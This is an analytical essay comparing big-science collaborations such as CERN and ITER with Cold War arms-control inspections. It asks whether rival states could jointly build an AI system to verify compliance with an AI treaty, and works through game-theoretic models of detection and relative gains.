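# Do high security stakes make a joint AI verifier harder or easier to achieve than big science?

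## What is being compared: shared laboratories, arms inspections and a jointly built AI verifier

Some states that distrust each other have jointly paid for scientific facilities and shared the results. Others have let inspectors from an enemy state stand at the gates of their missile factories and check what left. Researchers who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both kinds of cooperation, but they disagree about which is the better guide. The disagreement matters most for the proposal that rivals such as the United States and China could jointly build an AI system to check whether each of them is keeping the agreement.

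### Laboratories and inspections

Big science is research that costs too much for most single states, so several of them do it together in shared facilities. The usual examples are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and the International Space Station. Partners contribute money, equipment or staff, and gain knowledge and the experience of building the facility. The research does not involve checking how the partners behave. If one partner fails to deliver its share, the project runs late and the others pay more, but this usually does not make them easier to attack. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" borrow this model.

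Arms control covers agreements between potential enemies to limit weapons or military behaviour. Restraint is hard to observe, so the parties need verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement. States can do some of this through national technical means, which are their own monitoring tools, such as satellites, that need no access to the other side's territory. Where those fall short, inspectors have to visit. Uppsala University (2026) describes inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans x-rayed any container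 big enough to hold a banned missile, according to the essay *If you can't trust then verify*. This is called party-on-party inspection because the states in an agreement inspect each other, with no separate body in between.

Access of this kind is hard to negotiate, and the talks sometimes fail. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from a natural tremor, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Each visit would provide some assurance but also give the visitors a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the findings of seismologists. The two sides never agreed on a number,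 and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### Two meanings of joint AI verification

AI verification means checking whether a state's development or use of AI follows agreed rules. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it similarly, as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. "Joint" AI verification can mean two different things.

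They may mean only that states check each other's AI activity, with whatever tools they have. Daley works through a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computing, and to have every such run monitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, which both states govern, compares the records with inventories of chips and asks for access when something looks wrong. The scheme doesn't require an AI to do the checking, and clerks could do a fair amount of it. There are many technical proposals of this general kind, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) alone sets out six layers of verification.

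In the other, more ambitious meaning, a joint AI verifier is an AI system that rival states build or control together and that does some of the checking. Suppose a treaty forbids training AI models on instructions for making pathogens. To confirm that a state has obeyed, someone must examine the data, code and logs from its training runs. No government would give these to a rival, who could use them to copy its best systems. A joint verifier would instead examine them on a sealed computer, report only whether the state had kept the rule, and then erase what it had read.

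Much of an AI verifier's appeal is that it can be erased. An inspector at Votkinsk could watch trucks without learning how to build what was in them, but an engineer who has studied a competitor's training code cannot unlearn it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) makes the point in favour of computer code generally, arguing that people notice and remember things, while programmers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires, and all parties can inspect that code down to the byte. Being able to inspect the code is probably less of an advantage when the verifier is a large AI model, because the model consists of billions of numbers, and both sides can confirm that they are looking at the same numbers without knowing how the model will behave.

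Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) explain the general form of this idea with an old puzzle in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes to each other. They agree on an AI model, the exact question to ask it, the permitted inputs (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Each enters a number, and both read the answer. This is safe only if the model keeps no memory of what it has seen, both millionaires can check that information flows only along the agreed path, and the model is capable and trustworthy enough for the task.

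Cryptographers solved the millionaires' puzzle decades ago without AI, and with mathematical guarantees. An AI model is useful for questions that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a large body of code obeys a rule phrased in ordinary language. But the guarantees then become a matter of judgement about the model and its surroundings. Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google, say that existing technology achieves all of the required properties only in part.

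*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a small working version, in which an AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed so that outsiders can neither read nor alter what runs there. The auditor searches the owner's private files and may return only one of four verdicts: true, false, unsure or error. The outside party chooses the questions but never sees the files or the auditor's reasoning. Each verdict carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits through the answers, about as much as ten letters of plain text. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, asking, for instance, whether the code implemented what the paper described. The trial shows that the system runs, but it is little evidence of how the system would fare between states, because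 none of the code's owners was a great power hiding a weapons programme. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops the same approach for cases with several verifiers.

In the treaty case, such a system would be joint because both governments had agreed on every part of it: the chips, the model, the questions, the permitted answers and the building. Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He thinks commercial versions of the protective hardware would probably be inadequate if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

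Two related proposals are easy to mistake for a joint AI verifier. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman presents an idea from Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, for a "trust adjudicator" that the US and China would install in the AI products they build together. It would judge each of a machine's actions before the machine took it, whereas a joint verifier would judge whether a government had kept a treaty. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries back a single AI laboratory, even though those racing to build AI believe the stakes are existential. This would be big science at higher stakes than anyone has tried, but the laboratory's purpose would be to make AI, and checking would be at most a by-product.

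### The two views

Sceptics about a joint AI verifier can argue as follows.

1. Rival states keep joint technical projects going only when no partner can turn the results directly against another.
2. Advanced AI has direct military uses, so a state can turn whatever it learns about a rival's AI against that rival.
3. A joint verifier cannot do its work, and the partners cannot build it, without exposing valuable secrets about each side's AI.
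4. States refuse an arrangement when they expect exposure to cost them more than the other side's restraint is worth.
5. Therefore rival states will not build a joint AI verifier, however well they have cooperated in physics.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe come closest to this in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They think AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that it falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces, but one who examined a leading AI model thoroughly enough to verify anything would likely see algorithms, training data and plans for use, and so learn about both the host's army and its economy. They conclude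 that the security risks of such openness "inevitably outweigh the benefits of cooperative restraint."

They accept only part of the sceptical argument. Their case is mainly about secrets, with high stakes in the background, and they make no comparison with physics laboratories. They still see room for cooperation, and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, with regular audits of the military systems.

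The opposing argument starts from the Cold War.

1. States accept limits on themselves when an unrestrained race threatens each of them with a grave loss that neither can prevent alone.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union faced such a loss from nuclear weapons, and they agreed to limits and inspections while thoroughly distrusting each other.
3. Advanced AI threatens today's rivals with losses on a similar scale.
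4. Engineers can design checks that expose little enough for both sides to accept.
5. Therefore high stakes give rival states a reason to build a joint AI verifier, and the history of arms control shows that they can act on such a reason.

Several writers accept large parts of this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, and it makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws lessons for AI treaties from the nuclear record and recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. Harack thinks AI verification resembles arms control far more than it resembles everyday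 rule-checking. Tim Fist, speaking in the Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties*, supports the fourth premise with the example of seismic monitoring, which made a treaty against nuclear tests possible. But most of these writers have chips, data centres and inspection of code in mind, and few of them extend the argument to an AI system that the rivals build together.

The two sides disagree directly about secrets. Sceptics think that checking must expose too much, and their opponents think that engineers can keep exposure low. When they discuss stakes, they are mostly answering different questions. One side is explaining why physicists from rival states could work together, and the other is explaining why rival generals accepted inspectors.

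### Reasoning from precedent

No rival states are known to have built a joint AI verifier, so the comparison has to rely on analogy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, kept the studies that engaged with an actual nuclear case or theory, and sorted them by problem: the early governance of a new technology, security strategy between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

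Critics of the analogy point to many differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is used throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear technology from early on. AI also changes faster, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face the same danger. Many scholars therefore doubt that an AI agency could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

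Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Much of the literature draws on nuclear history for concepts, precedents and warnings rather than as a template. Concepts such as deterrence help analysts say exactly how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. The history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once discussed equally radical ones. One warning is the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which states would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. On one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Scholars who hold this view attribute the later success of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons to the superpowers having by then become vulnerable to each other.

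This is a good argument for reading nuclear history, but it does not settle which part to read. Hatz's search terms included both "CERN" and "arms control", and her categories follow problems in AI governance, so the review does not compare shared laboratories with inspections or sort cases by whether they worked. Daley draws a narrower lesson from arms control, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". In his view, arms control can teach people how to think about access, leakage and doubt, but some of its agreements depended on parity and mutual vulnerability, and both may be absent from an AI race that one side might win permanently.

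A fair comparison has to include failures, because high stakes and deep distrust do not always lead to inspection. Both were present at Votkinsk, where inspection succeeded, and in the 1963 test-ban talks, which produced no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, partly, Daley notes, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Over decades of arms control talks, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, which may be the most uncomfortable precedent for a jointly built instrument.

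The cases also need to differ in the conditions that might matter, such as how exposed each side was to the other, how much an inspector could learn, and whether one side could respond to cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation. If every success shared all of these conditions, nobody could tell which ones led to it. Cases that fall between shared laboratories and arms inspections help add this variety. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, in which rivals did technical work together on matters close to their weapons. Ding found that the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high level of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

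The claim that high stakes caused arms control is hard to test, even with a careful comparison, because it depends on what would have happened without them. Nobody can rerun the Cold War with lower stakes, and for some questions, as scholars in Hatz's review admit, history offers a single case. The claim that high stakes rule out cooperation is easier to test, because one clear counterexample would refute it.

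## What high stakes do to a bargain

People who say that an AI agreement has high stakes may mean any of three things. The first is the gains from agreement, or what both sides save by keeping a deal instead of racing or fighting. The second is the temptation to cheat, or what a state expects to gain by secretly breaking the deal. The third is the harm a state suffers when inspectors checking its compliance learn things that would help a rival attack or overtake it.

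The benefit of an agreement, the temptation to cheat and the danger of inspection can rise and fall separately. Two states that would both be ruined by a war with each other have a lot to gain from an agreement that makes war less likely, even if neither could gain much by cheating. A weapon that would let its first owner dictate terms to everyone else makes cheating very tempting. If a state builds a minor weapon in the same factory as its most secret ones, inspectors endanger the state however little the minor weapon matters.

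Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a dead zone for arms control because they worry about what inspectors would learn. Writers who are encouraged by the Cold War focus on what the superpowers stood to lose without an agreement. Both views of a joint AI verifier could be right about the factor they stress, but each also has to account for the temptation to cheat, which grows with some of the same dangers that make an agreement worth having.

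### A deal without inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a mathematical model that separates the three quantities. (Vaynman later wrote about the dead zone with Volpe.) Coe and Vaynman start by asking why states spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016, when rivals who cut their forces in step could have kept the same balance of power for less money.

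In the model, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something of value. B can try to arm. A can respond with an arms race, sanctions or war, which are all modeled as costly ways to stop B getting ahead. Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both states act as they would have without it.

Suppose first that A has no inspectors in B's territory and relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible if and only if

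δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols, without the authors' subscripts, mean the following:

- δ is a number below 1 that gives the worth of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what one attempt costs B.
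- W is what B can expect once it has newly armed.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.
- S is the gains from agreement: the total value available to both sides, minus what each would get if the deal collapsed.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It is the extra value of being armed instead of caught, multiplied by the chance of success and discounted because it arrives next period, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most S for good behaviour, because A would be better off without the deal if it had to offer more. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds and so becomes public (λ), or if the attempt fails and A detects it (τ(1 − λ)).

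Solving for τ gives the lowest detection rate that sustains a deal:

τ ≥ [ (δλ(W − V) − k) / (δS) − λ ] / (1 − λ)

The following example uses invented numbers. For simplicity, it takes as given what each side gets after a collapse, which Coe and Vaynman's full model derives from the rest of the game. Let δ be 0.99, so that a prize worth 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. Without a deal, a conflict would leave A with 80 and B with 10 and waste the remaining 10, so S = 10. A newly armed B could expect 60, so W − V = 60 − 10 = 50. Each attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success.

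B's temptation is then 0.99 × 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3.95. Dividing by δS, which is 9.9, gives about 0.40. Subtracting λ leaves 0.30, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.33. A must therefore detect about a third of B's attempts in the period when B makes them. Other values give other answers:

| Gains from agreement (S) | Prize for successful cheating (W − V) | Cost of an attempt (k) | Lowest detection rate (τ) |
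|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 33% |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 25 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 89% |
| 20 | 100 | 2 | 33% |

Doubling the gains from agreement cuts the detection A needs from 33% to 11%. Doubling the prize for cheating instead raises it to 89%. Doubling the gains, the prize and the cost together leaves it unchanged, because each term in the condition contains one of them and the common factor cancels. So even if AI has raised the stakes tenfold, whether a deal is easier or harder depends on how large the stakes are relative to one another.

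The cost of an attempt may not rise as fast as the stakes. If the gains and the prize both double while an attempt still costs 1, A needs to detect 39% of attempts, and if they keep growing together, that figure approaches 44%. In that case, very large stakes make a bargain slightly harder to reach but come nowhere near ruling it out.

The kind of danger that is growing matters much more. Suppose war becomes more destructive and would leave B with 5 instead of 10. The gap between what B gets by arming successfully and what it gets if caught, W − V, rises to 55. But the gains from agreement also rise, to 15, and the detection rate A needs falls to 22%. Suppose instead that war is as bad as before but the forbidden weapon is more decisive, so that a newly armed B could expect 80 instead of 60. The gains stay at 10, W − V rises to 70, and A needs to detect 55% of attempts. People fear that advanced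 AI could bring both a more ruinous war and a more decisive weapon, which have opposite effects on the bargain.

Coe and Vaynman infer from the condition that a deal limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a state that already has a hundred. They add that warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, since ships are large and look nothing like their civilian counterparts. In their Cold War example, an early proposal to freeze strategic arms failed, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded after each superpower had become more confident that it could monitor the other by its own means. AI software seems closer to cyber weapons than to warships, although large data centres are fairly hard to hide.

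The condition leaves out the harm from inspection because nobody inspects anything. If A's own intelligence is too weak, B has to admit inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman add a second condition that limits how much the inspectors can safely learn. They argue that if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation. A joint AI verifier that can output only yes or no is attractive for this reason.

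That "always" depends on an assumption that might fail for AI. In the worked example, once S drops below about 4, even certain detection is not enough, because a single attempt is worth more to B than the whole reward for complying. Coe and Vaynman rule this out by assuming that periods are short, so B has little chance of success before A can react. This is reasonable for uranium enrichment, which takes months or years. But if a state could go from an innocent-looking data centre to a decisive advantage before its rival had finished debating the evidence, λ would be large, and detecting every attempt would not be enough to sustain the deal.

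The model also assumes that A sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 had to deal with false alarms, because an earthquake could be mistaken for a nuclear test.

### The case that high stakes block agreement

Scholars of international relations made this argument long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. The version below combines the work of several of them.

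1. A state whose partner cheats on a security agreement can lose far more, and far faster, than one whose partner cheats on a trade agreement.
2. States therefore care whether a deal helps a rival more than it helps them.
3. The more hostile two states are, the less willing each is to limit its arms.
4. Hostile states want incompatible things, so no arms agreement can serve them both.
5. Therefore states reach arms agreements only when little depends on them.

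Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, contrasts security cooperation with trade. Both can take the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. Players who expect to meet again can still cooperate, because each can retaliate later if the other cheats. A government whose partner breaks a tariff agreement loses some trade and can raise its own tariffs again, but one that disarms when its partner has not may lose a war and be unable to retaliate. Lipson adds that military cheating is harder to monitor and that governments are quicker to see security as a contest only one side can win.

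In the terms of the model, Lipson is describing a large W − V, a large λ and a small τ. Each of these does make a deal harder, but his argument leaves out S. The gains from agreement are also larger in security, because both sides lose some income if a trade deal fails, while they may go to war if a security deal fails. Lipson gives a good reason to expect agreements about weapons to be rarer than agreements about tariffs and more heavily monitored, but not to expect that there will be none.

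Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, presses a different worry. Optimists had supposed that if two states could solve the problem of cheating, they would take any deal that made both better off. Grieco, defending the realist school, replied that with no world government to protect them, states also ask who gains more, because a partner can use its larger gain against them later. He wrote this as a formula. In different letters, to avoid a clash with the model above, a state that gains g while its partner gains h values the deal at

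g − r(h − g)

where r measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose a deal gives Washington 3 and Beijing 5. If r is 1, Washington values it at 3 − 1 × 2 = 1 and signs. If r is 2, the value is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and Washington refuses, although the deal would have left it better off. Grieco expected r to be higher between old adversaries, and higher for security than for economics. If he is right, an AI agreement between the United States and China is about the worst case there is.

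The replies do not fully remove the problem. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation when there are only two players, and an AI race between two leading powers comes close to that. But he shows that the concern matters much less when there are more competitors or when the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore matters what sort of game an AI race is.

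Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asks where r comes from. In his model, states care only about doing well for themselves, and they worry about a rival's gains when their circumstances make those gains dangerous. If war does little enough damage to be worth fighting, a rival can turn a small advantage into conquest, and cooperation fails. If war is ruinous, the rival can do little with a small advantage, and cooperation can survive. High stakes therefore favour agreement when they take the form of a terrible war, as in the worked example. Nuclear-armed states are already in that position, unless AI lets one of them fight a nuclear power with little damage to itself.

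Negotiators can also ease concerns about relative gains by combining many measures into one package. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, observes that a narrow measure usually favours one side. In a package, these biases tend to cancel out, and the joint gain grows relative to any party's competitive advantage. The drawback, which Schelling recognised, is that experts find it easier to judge measures one at a time.

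The strategist Colin Gray makes the boldest version of this case in *House of Cards* (1992). He reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks from 1969 onwards, and concluded that arms agreements reflect the state of international relations without affecting it. In his view, the more two states want to fight, the less they want limits on their weapons, so agreements are "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase his publisher adapts from the columnist George Will. Bauer, who does not accept this conclusion, states the paradox as arms control being impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible.

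Gray still has followers in Washington. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms treaty with Britain or France. It might want one with Russia or China, but he argues that those governments are trying to overturn the international order that America is trying to preserve, and that no treaty can reconcile the two aims. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, is vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, a research organisation that often returns to this argument. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes Gray's joke, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", and says that arms control must fail between politically hostile states, above all when the opponent is authoritarian.

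In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis is broadly sympathetic to arms control, but he concedes that its great successes under Mikhail Gorbachev came as the Soviet Union was becoming more liberal. He credits them less to technology or shifts in the balance of power than to changes inside the Soviet system. The inspectors at Votkinsk arrived in that period, when the two sides were becoming less hostile, so their example may not apply to enemies whose hostility isn't easing.

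Even so, hostility cannot be the whole explanation. Between the world wars the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces, though the same governments were negotiating with the same suspicions in both cases. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. Spies could keep track of battleships, while limits on land and air forces would have required inspections that Britain feared would expose its weaknesses. Gray might reply that the naval treaties were unimportant, and they did not prevent the Second World War. But if signing a treaty is taken as proof that it was unimportant, no treaty could count against the paradox, and we would have to dismiss all of the roughly 225 arms control agreements that states have concluded since 1713.

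The weakest premise in the case is that an agreement cannot serve states that want incompatible things. Trachtenberg's main example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, is evidence against it. The treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American officials, he says, hoped that leaving their own population vulnerable would persuade Moscow that it did not need a larger arsenal. Moscow wanted to hold back American technology in an area where the Soviets were behind, and it built up its offensive missiles after signing. If this is right, the two governments had opposed aims and still agreed on a text.

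Such mixed motives are common. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons for wanting arms agreements: to reduce weapons and the influence of those who promote them, to remove weapons that reward striking first, and to gain an advantage over a dangerous rival. He finds that even within the American side, all three lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Parties can reach an agreement while wanting different things from it, as buyers and sellers do.

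Trachtenberg's complaint about enforcement is stronger. He lists repeated Soviet and Russian violations, and the National Institute for Public Policy says that Washington typically avoids acting on violations because it wants to keep the process going. In the model, A always punishes the cheating it detects. If A punished only half of it, A would have to detect 66% of attempts in the worked example, instead of 33%, to deter B equally well. A joint AI verifier could give both governments the same unwelcome finding at the same time, but it could not make either of them act on it.

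### The case that shared danger makes agreement possible

The opposing case also has a long history. Its premises are these.

1. Rivals can both lose from a war or an arms race, so they have some interests in common even in military matters.
2. The worse the danger they share, the more each of them gains from an agreement that reduces it.
3. The more each gains from an agreement, the less certain it has to be that the other side is complying.
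4. Therefore, if the shared danger is great enough, rivals can rely on imperfect verification.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic statement of the common interest in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage that Jervis quotes, they defined the essential feature of arms control as recognising a common interest and "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military affairs. As Jervis says, this was a stronger claim than it now sounds. Even committed cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow might have something to discuss, but Schelling and Halperin claimed that the two had major reasons to cooperate in the area where everyone assumed their conflict was sharpest.

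Much of their reasoning concerned surprise attack. If striking first gives a large advantage and each side thinks war is likely, even a peaceful state may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Both sides would be safer if neither could gain by striking first. Schelling writes that the superpowers also shared an interest in avoiding false alarms, keeping third parties from dragging them into a war, and saving money on weapons that cancel each other out. He thought that none of this depended on trust, and that two governments might find agreement easier if they admitted their distrust. He notes that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

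This establishes that enemies can have common interests, which few people now deny, but it doesn't show how large those interests are compared with everything else the enemies want. Jervis points out that if one side is bent on expansion, both may still want to avoid an accidental war, but many measures that would be good for arms control will be bad military policy for the side trying to stop the expansion. A government with allies to protect may also be unwilling to give up a threatening weapon. Schelling's own example from 1960 was the pause in nuclear testing, which the superpowers were observing without a formal treaty or inspections because each expected the other to resume if it did. He wondered how long the pause would last, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

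In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant to those who want the United States to race for it that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make the race a mistake. A rival that expects a decisive defeat has good reason to attack first. Losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower's army would be terrible. And whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the country that won the race.

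They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and prefers to race only if the other races. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a state trusts the other side to hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to exceed 50%. This is the logic behind Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation." They add that states with so much to gain would also accept some exposure of their secrets.

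Concern about relative gains does little to hinder joint restraint here, as Snidal's result suggests. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 2 + 2r to a state, where r is how much it cares about the gap relative to its own gain. Joint restraint is still worth 10 because it creates no gap. The state would prefer to race alone only if it cared more than four times as much about the gap as about its own gain.

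Greater gains from agreement lower the certainty a state needs only if the other payoffs stay the same, and a decisive weapon would probably change them. If being the only one to hold back is a catastrophe worth −20 instead of 0, each side needs to be 72% sure the other will hold back. If instead racing alone pays 9 rather than 2, each needs to be 50% sure. If racing alone pays more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough in a single round. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, because it depends on their ratios, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

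Katzke and Futerman answer that racing alone is a bad choice because the racer is likely to provoke a war, lose control of its creation or lose its freedom. Everything depends on this claim, and governments may not believe it. In an example from their own paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad, so a government concerned with survival would build.

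Washington would reverse the decision if a check convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%. But if Washington put its own risk of losing control at 1%, it would have to be 99% sure that China was holding back. The better a government thinks it can control the technology, the more reliable a verifier it will demand. So the shared danger reduces the need for verification only to the extent that leaders on both sides fear their own AI as well as each other's.

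The argument also applies to only part of AI. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They are more hopeful about superintelligence projects because these need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and governments can keep apart from the computers that run military AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they are counting on a high τ without inspectors. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them train with far less computing. States would then need to look inside data centres, and the secrets that worry Vaynman and Volpe would matter again.

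Leaders must also notice the danger before they will act on it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks today's great powers show little interest in arms control partly because nothing has frightened their leaders as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Even a government that wants a deal may hide its eagerness, since a rival who sees it will demand more concessions. Some in Moscow, for instance, would like to hold back nuclear talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. The more valuable an agreement is, the more a government can demand from a rival that wants it more, and this bargaining can delay a treaty for years even when both governments agree it would leave them better off.

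## How far CERN, ITER and the space station depended on low security stakes

CERN and the International Space Station give little support to scepticism about a joint AI verifier. Sceptics assume that rival states keep a joint technical project going only when no partner can turn the results against another. If that explained the success of CERN, ITER and the space station, all three would have dealt in things of little military value, and rivals would have stayed together for as long as that remained true. CERN's work did have little military value, but the rivals did not stay together, and the space station hardly fits the explanation at all.

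### CERN and the break with Russia

CERN's founders wrote something like the sceptics' premise into its constitution, choosing research with few secrets and letting members withhold any that arose. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Under Article III, members must help people and technical information move between them, but any member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

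CERN also had the advantage that its founding members were mostly on the same side in the Cold War, which people who cite it as a model for rivals tend to overlook. All twelve were European, most were American allies, and none belonged to the Soviet bloc. Yugoslavia was communist but had broken with Moscow. The Soviet Union and later Russia were not members, but their physicists took part under cooperation agreements. Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*.

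CERN's council of member states suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, according to the London research institute Chatham House. In December 2023 the council decided to let the cooperation agreement with Russia run out. Such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Russia's agreement expired on 30 November 2024, ending CERN's relations with Russian institutions, but Russian scientists could stay if an institute elsewhere employed them. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, which counts as an international organisation because it has 16 member countries. That agreement was still active when Physics Today reported the break, and several hundred of the thousand scientists had come from Dubna.

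CERN says that the council acted "in light of the ongoing invasion". Particle physics had not acquired a military use since the cooperation began. Its low military value had made the cooperation easy to start, but did not protect it once the member states had a different reason to end it.

### ITER and the opening of fusion research

The history of fusion gives the sceptics better evidence. Magnetic fusion uses magnetic fields to hold very hot hydrogen in place until its nuclei join and release energy. In the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all studied it in secret, partly because a fusion reactor would give off neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. According to Chuyanov's slides for an ITER seminar on the history of fusion, by 1956 states had found other ways to get plutonium and the military had lost interest. Fusion had also turned out to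 be much harder than expected, so the scientists wanted help.

That year Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, lectured on Soviet fusion research at Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory. Western scientists were eager to share their own work in return, but many officials were reluctant, especially in Washington, where they suspected a trick to get secrets out of "politically naïve physicists", according to ITER's account of the period. The scientists needed two years to persuade them that fusion was, at that stage, basic science with no strategic value. On 30 August 1958 Britain and the United States announced that they had declassified their programmes, according to the newspaper article *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*. In September, scientists from the three countries compared their work at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

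So enemies opened a field to each other only after each had concluded that it had little there to hide. This example supports the sceptics. Each side now expected less harm from letting the other see its research, but the wider stakes remained high. The superpowers were still bitter opponents, both now had hydrogen bombs, and a crisis over Berlin began that November.

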